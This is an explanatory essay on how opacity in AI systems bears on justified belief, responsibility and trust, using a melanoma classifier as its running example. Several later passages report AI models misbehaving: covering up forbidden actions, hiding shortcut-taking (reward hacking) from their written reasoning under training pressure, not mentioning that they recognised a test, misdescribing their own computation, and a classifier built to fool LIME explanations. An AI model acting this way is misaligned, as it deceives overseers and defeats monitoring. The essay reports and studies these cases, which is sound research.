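# How the ethics and epistemology of AI connect: opacity, trust and responsibility

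## The questions that ethics and epistemology share about AI

Epistemology studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. Ethics studies how people ought to act and what they owe each other. AI connects the two because people now act on the outputs of systems whose workings they cannot follow. Doubt about whether to believe an output soon becomes doubt about how to treat someone.

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole on a patient's back and runs the picture through a diagnostic model. The model displays an 89% probability of melanoma, the deadliest kind of skin cancer. It gives no explanation for the figure, and she has no way to check how it was produced.

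The case adapts one from Pozzi and Durán's *From ethics to epistemology and back again* (2024), in which the imaginary system also lists the features behind its result (the mole is 98% asymmetrical and 8 millimetres long). Without that list, the case is close to the situation described in Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). The doctor can interpret the result, and in many cases even verify it later, but she cannot explain how the algorithm reached it. Developers are producing more and more such tools, according to *Artificial intelligence in melanoma diagnosis* (2024), which also discusses what doctors should do when they and the tool disagree.

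When a clinician receives a result from an AI system, the questions are whether she may believe it, whether she may act on it, who is responsible if it is wrong, and what the patient may demand of her.

The first two questions can have different answers. Had the screen shown 30%, she would not believe that the mole was a melanoma, but she might still be right to cut it out, since a small scar is less harmful than a missed cancer. A doctor can also be justified in believing an output but not in acting on it. Pozzi and Durán imagine a system that reliably recommends chemotherapy for a patient who rejects blood transfusions on principle. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which in this patient would call for a transfusion. The doctor has good grounds for believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but she is still not justified in giving it. Durán and Jongsma add a case in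 which two doctors believe the same output but act differently. An algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Both doctors want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

Those who might be responsible in the mole case include the dermatologist, the hospital that bought the model and the company that built it. Some critics hold that doctors cannot be responsible for results they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for their use of MRI scanners, though few of them could fully explain how the scanners work.

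The patient's claims depend partly on what the dermatologist knows. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that informed consent requires truth, because nobody can meaningfully agree to a treatment based on false information, or on information that the doctor presents with more certainty than she has. Patients also expect reasons. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* points out that a doctor who gives a diagnosis should be able to retrace the steps that led to it, at least afterwards, and that an opaque model makes this hard. Durán and Jongsma, however, think that the patient mostly needs an explanation of the possible treatments and their consequences, which the dermatologist can give without being able to explain the algorithm.

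### Written programs and learned ones

A programmer could write a mole checker by hand. It would measure the mole and apply textbook rules, such as printing a warning if the mole is wider than 6 millimetres and its two halves do not match. The program might work poorly, but anyone who reads code could find the line that triggered a warning and dispute its rule.

The dermatologist's model is built differently. Engineers start with a neural network, essentially a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the answers are worthless. The engineers feed in thousands of photographs that doctors have already labelled as melanoma or harmless. For each photograph, a training procedure compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer less wrong. After many rounds, the answers become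 good. The engineers then test the network on labelled photographs that weren't used in training, and if it does well on those, they can sell it.

Nobody wrote a rule about moles. The engineers know the training procedure exactly and can print out all of the model's millions of weights, but none of them is labelled "asymmetry". So the engineers can explain how the model was made but may still be unable to say why it gave this mole 89%.

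Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from data, and their makers do not fully understand how the models work either. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing a tomato plant. The gardener waters and weeds, but the plant's workings remain a mystery. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

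A model can pass its tests by relying on an irrelevant feature. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, describes a classifier that separates wolves from wolf-like dogs with a high reported success rate. Every wolf photograph used to build it had snow on the ground, and the classifier relies on the snow. Its success rate holds only for pictures composed in the same way, and the person deciding whether to take the animal home as a pet does not know this. A classifier for skin moles could similarly rely on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, if doctors mostly lay rulers beside moles that already worry them.

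The makers' ignorance of why a model gives an output has limits, and it may shrink. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington used a second AI system to examine dermatology classifiers. They trained it to produce thousands of altered pictures of skin lesions that looked more benign or more malignant to the classifier, and human experts helped them work out what was driving the results. Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He maintains that people can now understand most of the single neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large language models. But understanding the units is not enough to explain why the whole network produced a particular output. Anthropic's interpretability team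 long aimed to understand fully the mechanisms inside neural networks. In December 2026, the team described a shift towards research likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The makers of a model may not know why it gives an output, and whether they ever could remains an open question.

### What the 89% means

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the dermatologist's model is calibrated, about 89 of every 100 moles to which it gives an 89% probability of melanoma are melanomas. A typical classifier's last step converts the network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100%, even if those percentages are badly off. To check the model's calibration, somebody has to collect the moles marked 89%, wait for the laboratory results and count the melanomas.

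A calibrated model can still be useless. In a clinic where 5% of moles are melanomas, a model that gives every mole a 5% chance of being a melanoma is perfectly calibrated but can't help doctors tell which moles are melanomas. A model that has been reliable in one place may also not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

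When a model has to give a plain yes or no, it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless mole classified as melanoma, and a false negative is a melanoma classified as harmless. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 moles through a model, 50 of them melanomas, and the model classifies 90% of each group correctly. It catches 45 melanomas and misses 5, but it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless moles. Only 45 of the 140 flagged moles, about a third, are melanomas. A doctor who hears that the model is "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged mole has a 90% chance of being melanoma is seriously mistaken. The 89% on the dermatologist's screen is different because, if it is calibrated for patients like hers, it already reflects how rare melanomas are.

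Justification makes a belief properly held rather than a lucky guess. A doctor who diagnoses a melanoma by tossing a coin and happens to be right has a true belief but no justification. A justified belief can also be false. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 moles an 89% probability of being melanoma, about 11 will be harmless, but a dermatologist who believes each one is a melanoma has the same grounds in those 11 cases as in the rest.

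A good record of calibration directly supports the belief that the chance of melanoma is 89%, which is different from the belief that the mole is a melanoma. Philosophers disagree about how high a probability must be before the doctor may drop the number and simply believe the diagnosis, and some doubt that a number alone is ever enough. The standard in *Beyond Automation* is whether a doctor can reasonably treat the probability as knowledge for this decision and this patient, rather than whether the probabilities are accurate on average.

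### How belief, harm and blame connect

Three links run between the epistemic side of the case and the ethical side.

Opacity can weaken the grounds for belief. On a definition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to someone who does not know all the elements of it that matter to whether she should believe the result. If the dermatologist knew that the model had picked up the mole's ragged border, she could check the border herself, and if she knew that it had picked up a ruler in the image, she could ignore the result. Because the model is opaque to her, she can do neither. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using an opaque system can undermine a doctor's knowledge when the stakes are high, even if the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma think opacity matters less, because a reliable process justifies a doctor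 in trusting the result whether or not anyone can follow the process, though it does not by itself justify her in acting on the result.

The harm of an error can raise the standard of evidence. Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in 1953, and Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor retell it in *Responsible AI for Research*. Scientists are rarely certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and the answer depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. A scientist who calls a substance safe to eat is partly judging how bad it would be to poison people. In the clinic, 89% confidence that a patient has cancer may be ample for removing some tissue for a biopsy, but far too little for chemotherapy. No setting of a model is cautious about every kind of error, because a clinic that wants fewer false negatives from the same model has to accept more false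 positives.

Ignorance can excuse a person or incriminate her. Suppose the model does badly on a skin type that hardly appeared in its training photographs, and the dermatologist does not know this. Her ignorance counts in her favour if the manufacturer hid the weakness, but it is itself a fault if the manual warned of it and she never opened the manual. On Babushkina's strict view, someone who uses an AI system remains free and able to look for the relevant information, so she may be blameworthy for letting her own grasp of the situation decay, unless somebody deceived or forced her. Opacity fits neither case well. No amount of reading would have told the dermatologist how the model reached 89%, which seems to excuse her, but she knew that she did not know and used the model anyway.

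The links also affect one another. If high stakes raise the standard of evidence, a degree of opacity that is acceptable in a program for sorting holiday photographs may be too much in a cancer clinic, and a doctor who overlooks the difference may have no excuse.

### Two literatures

Philosophers have mostly worked on these questions in two separate groups, whose discussions Mussgnug and colleagues describe as "siloed". Philosophers of science study whether opaque models can produce discoveries and when their results are robust. Moral philosophers of technology study fairness, developers' responsibility and the effects of automation on social and political life.

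Philosophers of science and ethicists of technology both had reason to connect ethics with epistemology, and to some extent both did, from different starting points. Philosophers of science had spent decades attacking the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values may guide which questions scientists ask and how people use the findings, but should not influence the research in between. They were therefore used to asking how values shape what scientists accept. Ethicists of technology asked how failures of knowledge, such as opacity, cause harm. A well-known 2016 survey by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, which Pozzi and Durán examine, takes the second approach. It sorts worries about algorithms into three epistemic kinds, which concern the quality of the evidence, and two ethical kinds, which concern unfair outcomes and changes in how people live and see themselves. Only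 the difficulty of tracing harm to its cause and to somebody responsible counts as both epistemic and ethical.

*Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans, 2022) says the two fields remain "largely disconnected", partly because of how people handle transparency, meaning access to a system's inner workings. Calls for fair AI often turn into calls for transparency, which people then treat as a job for engineers and philosophers of science.

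Since about 2020, several philosophers have tried to connect the ethics and epistemology of AI, and the University of Twente in the Netherlands now has an Ethics and Epistemology of AI Initiative. These philosophers disagree about whether epistemology has to come first, as Durán and Jongsma hold, or whether the two fields are on an equal footing, as Russo and colleagues hold.

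## What it means for an AI system to be opaque

Humphreys's definition makes opacity a relation between a process, a person X and a time t, because it depends on what X knows at t about the elements of the process that matter to believing its result. The dermatologist's model may therefore be opaque to her but less so to the engineer who trained it, and it may become slightly less opaque to her after she reads the manual.

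*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) illustrates this with a program that prints "hello world". Suppose the programmer knows the processor's circuits and writes the program in machine code. It is not opaque to her, because she can justify every step, but the same program is opaque to almost everyone else. The paper also distinguishes two ways of failing to know the steps. A person may have no access to them, because the computer produces and discards them faster than she can read, or she may have a complete printout but not enough time to check it all.

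Humphreys added a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the elements that matter. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to mean impossible for a being with limited time, memory and mental powers. If it meant logically impossible, hardly anything would be essentially opaque, because there is no logical contradiction in a person following billions of steps. On their reading, most scientific computing qualifies, and so do neural networks. A network that classifies photographs can easily perform four billion multiplications per picture. If the dermatologist checked one multiplication a second without stopping, she would need about 127 years to check them all for one picture of a mole.

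After those 127 years she would know that the arithmetic was right, but she might still not know whether the ragged border affected the 89%. The philosopher Eric Winsberg describes this kind of opacity in climate models, whose makers do not always understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply his description to simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy and conclude that these are opaque too, so a program can be opaque even to experts without learning from data.

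The philosopher Julian Newman thinks that opacity is mostly a result of bad engineering, since well-designed software consists of modules that people can check and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good design deliberately hides a module's details, so that programmers who use it don't have to know them. Newman's approach is also hard to apply to neural networks, because the weights acquire their roles through training rather than from an engineer's design.

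### Which remedy fits which kind of opacity

Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traced opacity to corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the systems. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because of secrecy. Doboszewski and Elder note that its documentation suggests the model is simple enough to follow, but the owner does not let outsiders see it. The remedy is disclosure. A company that fears its competitors can disclose the program confidentially to an auditor, but this leaves it just as opaque to the defendant.

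Publishing the formula would not help a defendant who cannot read it. He needs either some training or, more realistically, an expert who works for him. When a model is opaque because of its size, disclosure and training help little, since even engineers who have all the weights may be unable to explain the 89%. A simpler model with steps that a person can follow might help, as might a tool that summarises what the large model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for simpler models wherever the stakes are high.

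Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks instead what someone could come to know about the system. She separates knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of its realisation in code, and of a particular run on particular hardware with particular data. A hand-written mole checker shows how someone can have some of this knowledge without the rest. A doctor may know the rule, which is to warn about any mole wider than 6 millimetres, but not that the programmer typed 60 by mistake. Or she may know the rule and have read the code, but not know that the camera software shrank the picture during one run, so that a 7-millimetre mole was measured as 5 millimetres.

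A plain description of the method would give her the rule, and open code with published tests would reveal the typing error. To catch Tuesday's mistake, somebody would need a log of the run that recorded the input, the software version and the machine. Creel holds that anyone who wants to reduce opacity has to consider all three levels. In a neural network, the code is usually the easiest to know, since it mostly multiplies and adds, and a log can record each run. The algorithm as a whole, meaning what the trained network has learned to compute, is the hard part to know. A law that only required companies to open their source code would leave the algorithm hidden.

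### Models that change after people have learned to use them

A dermatologist who has used the same model for two years knows things about it that are not in any manual. For example, she may have noticed that it overrates moles with hairs across them, so she discounts those scores. If the manufacturer then retrains the model, a photograph that scored 70% last week might now score 40%, and she cannot tell whether the retraining fixed the hair problem or introduced a new one.

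This is update opacity, a term the philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced in 2025. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops the idea further. It occurs when even expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. The dermatologist could never explain the 70%, but she had learned how to interpret the model's scores. After the update, some of what she learned no longer applies, and she doesn't know which part. Copies of one model can also begin to behave differently if hospitals update them differently, so a doctor who changes jobs may apply her old habits to what is really a different model with the same name.

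Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways this happens. Sometimes the manufacturer kept no usable record of what changed. Sometimes the record exists, but a doctor in the middle of acute care has no chance to read it or finds it too technical to act on. Stopping all updates is not a good solution, because patients and equipment change and an old model gradually stops fitting them, and announcing every change would overwhelm doctors with notices.

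They propose thresholds instead. The maker would monitor how the system changes and tell users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on it, giving different users different information. The EU's AI Act already requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", but many changes too small to require one still matter to users. Hatherley also suggests restricting updates so that a model's behaviour stays the same where users depend on it.

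Setting the thresholds looks like the difficult part, because a shift that doesn't show up in a hospital's averages may be very important to the one doctor whose patients mostly have the skin type it affects.

### Explaining one output at a time

For opacity that comes from scale, a popular response is to leave the model as it is and explain single outputs. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is among the best-known methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* It needs no access to the weights, only permission to run the model many times. For the mole photograph it would work like this:

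1. Divide the photograph into patches, such as pieces of the mole's border, its centre and the skin around it.
2. Make perhaps a thousand copies and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of melanoma.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that the copies most like the original count most.
5. Fit a simple formula, usually a sum with one number per patch, that predicts the recorded probabilities as well as possible.
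6. Show the user the patches with the largest numbers.

If f is the model, g the simple formula and w the weight of a copy z, the fifth step looks for the g that minimizes the sum of w·(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, while keeping g short enough to read. If the probability usually drops sharply when the border is grey, the border gets a large number.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a wolf classifier to rely on snow, like the one Babushkina describes, and showed its answers to 27 people who had studied machine learning. Ten of them trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did.

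But the explanations are local, and a model with two inputs shows how serious that restriction is. Let the output be f = x1·x2, where x1 measures how ragged a mole's border is and x2 measures how dark the mole is. This model reacts only to moles that are both ragged and dark.

A ragged, pale mole is at the point (1, 0). At a nearby point, where x1 = 1 + a and x2 = b, the output is (1 + a)·b, or b + ab. If a and b are about 0.1, ab is only about 0.01, so the output is close to x2, and LIME would identify darkness as the only feature that matters here. A smooth, dark mole is at (0, 1). At a nearby point, where x1 = a and x2 = 1 + b, the output is a + ab, which is close to x1, so LIME would identify the border as the only feature that matters.

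Each explanation is accurate near its own point, but neither describes the model as a whole, in which each input determines how much the other counts. A doctor who took the first explanation as a general description would expect a smooth, extremely dark mole, at (0, 5), to score 5, but it scores 0. The average of the two explanations, half of x1 plus half of x2, is already wrong at (1, 0), where it predicts 0.5 and the model gives 0. Near (0, 0) the output is ab, so LIME would give both inputs almost no weight there.

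Looking at a wider neighbourhood does not help either. Suppose the altered copies scatter evenly around (1, 0), independently in each direction, with a standard deviation of s. If they all count equally, the best simple sum is still x2 alone, and it accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the variation in the output. That is 99% when s is 0.1 but only half when s is 1, so the same explanation becomes less accurate as the neighbourhood widens. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to the input would have changed the output, are also local.

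A dishonest company can also exploit the altered copies, because they do not look like real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that decided by race when it received data about real people and switched to a harmless rule when it detected altered copies. The explanations could then point to the harmless rule. So a tool meant to address opacity that comes from a model's scale can fail completely when the maker wants to hide how the model decides.

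### How much of a language model people can read

LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, but interpretability researchers also study what happens inside the model. They have the weights and can record the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output.

Interpretability researchers' aims have become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey gives some of the reasons for a similar shift at Anthropic. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade. Investigators need to find out what led to this, and a partial answer now is more useful to them than waiting for a complete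 theory.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most readable tools so far. It uses two extra copies of a language model. One copy receives a list of activations and describes them in ordinary language, and the other reconstructs the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, on the assumption that a description must contain much of the information in the numbers if they can be recovered from it. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the reconstructions score 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation is still missing.

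In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, turned the edited description back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in a rhyme from the edited plan, such as "mouse" or "house". This is decent evidence that the description captured some, but not all, of what the model used.

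The tool has also helped researchers find the cause of a practical problem. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the writer was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

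The descriptions can be false, and some mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that these inventions usually fit the text's theme. For example, if the text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by rereading the text, but a false description of what happened inside the model is much harder to catch. The training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward truth.

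Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find a model's hidden motivation. The researchers had trained the model to have this motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. With the paper's new tool, and without access to the training data behind the habits, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the researchers had deliberately given the model a motivation to find.

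Other tools rely on local slopes, like those in the toy function. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Researchers build it by averaging the model's local slopes over many positions in texts. Some positions contribute mostly noise and spoil the average, so the improved version sorts the activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It does better on their tests, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

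Cammarata is more hopeful about fully understanding networks than most of this section suggests. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames the model's design and weak tools, whereas many researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer made sense to people, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. If that holds for language models, much of the opacity that seemed inherent may have been temporary. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis.

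According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with tools based on methods that turn internal activity into text, although the team does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence. They make a model less opaque to people who have the weights and know how to use the tools. A doctor or patient who relies on the model benefits only if one of those people examines it on her behalf and tells her what they found.

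### Whether written reasoning removes the opacity

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an output of the same network that produces the answer, not a record of the computation, and it can omit or misdescribe what led to the answer. If it were such a record, readers could follow the steps, and most of the opacity that comes from scale would be gone.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a simple example of opacity. Researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

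Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, but there is no reason to assume that newer ones disclose such influences more often. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

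Training can make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026) present Google's approach to the safety of its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's account of that work describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests and does nothing else. At the start of the run, 11.2% of the shortcuts went unmentioned in the reasoning, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%.

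Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. The run was small and was not used for any released model. In a similar run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

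People keep reading the reasoning because it is still an easy way to catch many shortcuts. Even at the end of the bad run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of the ones it took. But a reader can't conclude that a model took no shortcut just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. The reasoning is also weaker evidence when a model is better at controlling what it writes there. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it about Gemini 3.1 Pro at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

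Tools that read activations offer a partial check. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool's descriptions showed signs that the model had recognised the test 16% of the time, though its written reasoning never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly verify what the model took the situation to be, so they checked the measure indirectly. When they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, the signs became less frequent, as they should if the tool works.

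A model's written reasoning can sometimes support its answer even if it doesn't record how the model reached that answer. If a language model writes out a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check it line by line without knowing what happened inside the network. A diagnosis usually can't be checked this way. Suppose a chatbot looks at the photograph and writes that the mole is probably a melanoma because its border is ragged. The dermatologist can check that the border is ragged, but plenty of harmless moles have ragged borders, so she still has to rely mostly on the chatbot's judgement. If that judgement was really based on the ruler at the edge of the picture, she can't learn this from the sentence about the border.

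## Justified belief in the output of an opaque system

A dermatologist who cannot find out how a model reached its 89% still has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers have two main accounts of what could justify her belief. One requires somebody to show how the output arose. Its rival, computational reliabilism, requires only that a reliable process produced the output. Durán and Jongsma, who think epistemology has to come before ethics, defend computational reliabilism for medicine.

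### Showing the path and testing the process

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Peter Richardson's team used a system from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help patients. The system proposed baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Durán (2026) uses the case in *Beyond Transparency* to compare the two accounts. Someone who wants to see how the output arose can look at the system's knowledge graph, a map of relations between diseases, genes and drugs. According to the graph, baricitinib should make it harder for the virus to enter cells and should also dampen inflammation, while several rival drugs do less. A reliabilist looks instead at how people built and tested the system and how well its methods have worked before.

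Durán defines justified belief under each account. Under transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and she has reasons to think that it really was reached that way. LIME's highlighted patches would count as showing this indirectly. Under computational reliabilism, she is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithmic system, one that gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time.

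According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking, so a child who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog, although she knows nothing about optics. In an example of Goldman's that Durán and Formanek quote, a bad espresso machine can make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine made the cup, the next one will probably be good too.

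Their own formula applies this to computers:

S is justified in believing p at t if m led S to that belief.

Here S is a person, p is a statement about the results of a computer simulation, t is a time, and m is a reliable computer simulation. Durán later extended the formula to machine learning, so m can also be the dermatologist's model. The formula does not require S to know how m works, so S can be justified in believing p even when m is opaque, as long as m is reliable.

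Goldman's version doesn't require the believer to have any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient for science, where people spend much of their time testing their methods. They add that a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable has to give reasons. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated begins by scattering households at random. If its random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the simulation is. The researcher therefore needs a reliable generator, a reliable test of the generator, and so on. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

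### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program correctly computes the mathematical model its makers had in mind, and validation checks whether the results match the world.
2. Robustness analysis, which compares a number of different models to see whether they agree on a result.
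3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
4. Expert knowledge.

They consider verification and validation the strongest source, and expertise alone rather weak because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic. They do not explain how to measure how much each source contributes.

The list fits simulations better than the mole model. A weather simulation starts from equations, and a programmer can check the code against them. Engineers can check that the mole model's code trains and runs the network as intended, but not that the weights follow the right rule for recognising melanoma, because nobody wrote such a rule down. The justification for believing the model's output therefore depends almost entirely on validation with labelled photographs. Robustness analysis may add little, since five networks that learned from the same photographs may all rely on the presence of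 a ruler.

Durán's later work replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator. Technical performance includes error rates, data handling and software testing. Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm uses the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. The social construction of reliability is the process in which other people debate, replicate and test the results. BenevolentAI's system did well on technical performance and on its use of biomedical knowledge, but other scientists pointed out that baricitinib can weaken the body's defences against viruses, which is dangerous for patients whose immune systems are already weak. Richardson's team accepted that this restricted the drug's use. The debate gave doctors better-grounded beliefs about the drug, although the system's original output had not changed.

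Durán also discusses a case from Caruana and colleagues, who studied models that predict the risk from pneumonia. The data showed that patients with asthma were at low risk. This was statistically correct, but doctors give such patients different care, and the low risk applied to patients who received it. A doctor who took the output to mean that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous, and sent the patient home, would be making a serious mistake. So a reliabilist has to be careful about p as well as m, because the same model can be reliable for one statement and unreliable for another that sounds almost the same.

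Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, and how an indicator confers reliability. So two careful people could check every indicator and still disagree about whether to believe the model's output.

### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán tests the two accounts on a notorious case. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend classifiers they had trained to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. Of these, 730 showed "criminals", though 330 of those men were wanted suspects whom a court had not necessarily convicted. The other 1,126 photographs came from the internet. Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier, of which a neural network did best, and announced a "law of normality", according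 to which the faces of law-abiding people resemble each other more than the faces of criminals do.

Wu and Zhang report that the network classified 89.51% of the 1,856 faces correctly, which means it got about 195 wrong. Labelling every face "non-criminal" would have been right about 61% of the time. Durán writes that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but this misreads the original figure of 0.9540, which is an area under a curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Tossing a coin would achieve 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC doesn't depend on where the classifier draws the line between the two labels, so it cannot be the share of faces labelled correctly.

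Still, 89.51% is far better than guessing. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) offer a simple explanation in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. All the criminals' photographs came from the police or security ministries, and all the others came from the web. Any difference between the two sources, however small, matches the labels perfectly, and a neural network will find it. The problem is even clearer in a later study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy. Its "criminals" were printed mugshots digitised with one model of camera, and its "non-criminals" were colour pictures of live people from five other collections. That network may have learned to recognise scanned prints. One of the two researchers told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract the paper.

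Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easy such a task is. They took 1,721 frontal faces from the mugshot collection and 1,721 from a public set of ordinary face photographs, and trained a simple classifier that could accurately identify which collection a picture came from.

Wu and Zhang had anticipated part of this objection. They cropped the pictures to the face, removed compression noise, and added other noise to mask any traces of the cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, still well above chance. They also gave the faces random labels, and accuracy dropped to 48%. This is decent evidence that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. But it doesn't answer Bowyer and colleagues, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between label and source.

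Some differences between the sources would remain after this cleaning. Most of the non-criminals' pictures were official portraits that firms had taken for their websites, so the men had a reason to look pleasant. Two of the three facial measurements that separated the groups involve the mouth. Wu and Zhang say they controlled for smiles but not for fainter expressions. They also report that their Chinese students found the typical non-criminal faces somewhat more relaxed. They could not control for the men's social and economic status, and they expect that doing so would have lowered accuracy.

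Cleaner photographs would not fix the label "criminal" itself. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one man: before he ever thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he has done it, in prison, and after his release. Any answer about which pictures show a criminal face implies that his face visibly changed at some point or that he was born with a criminal face.

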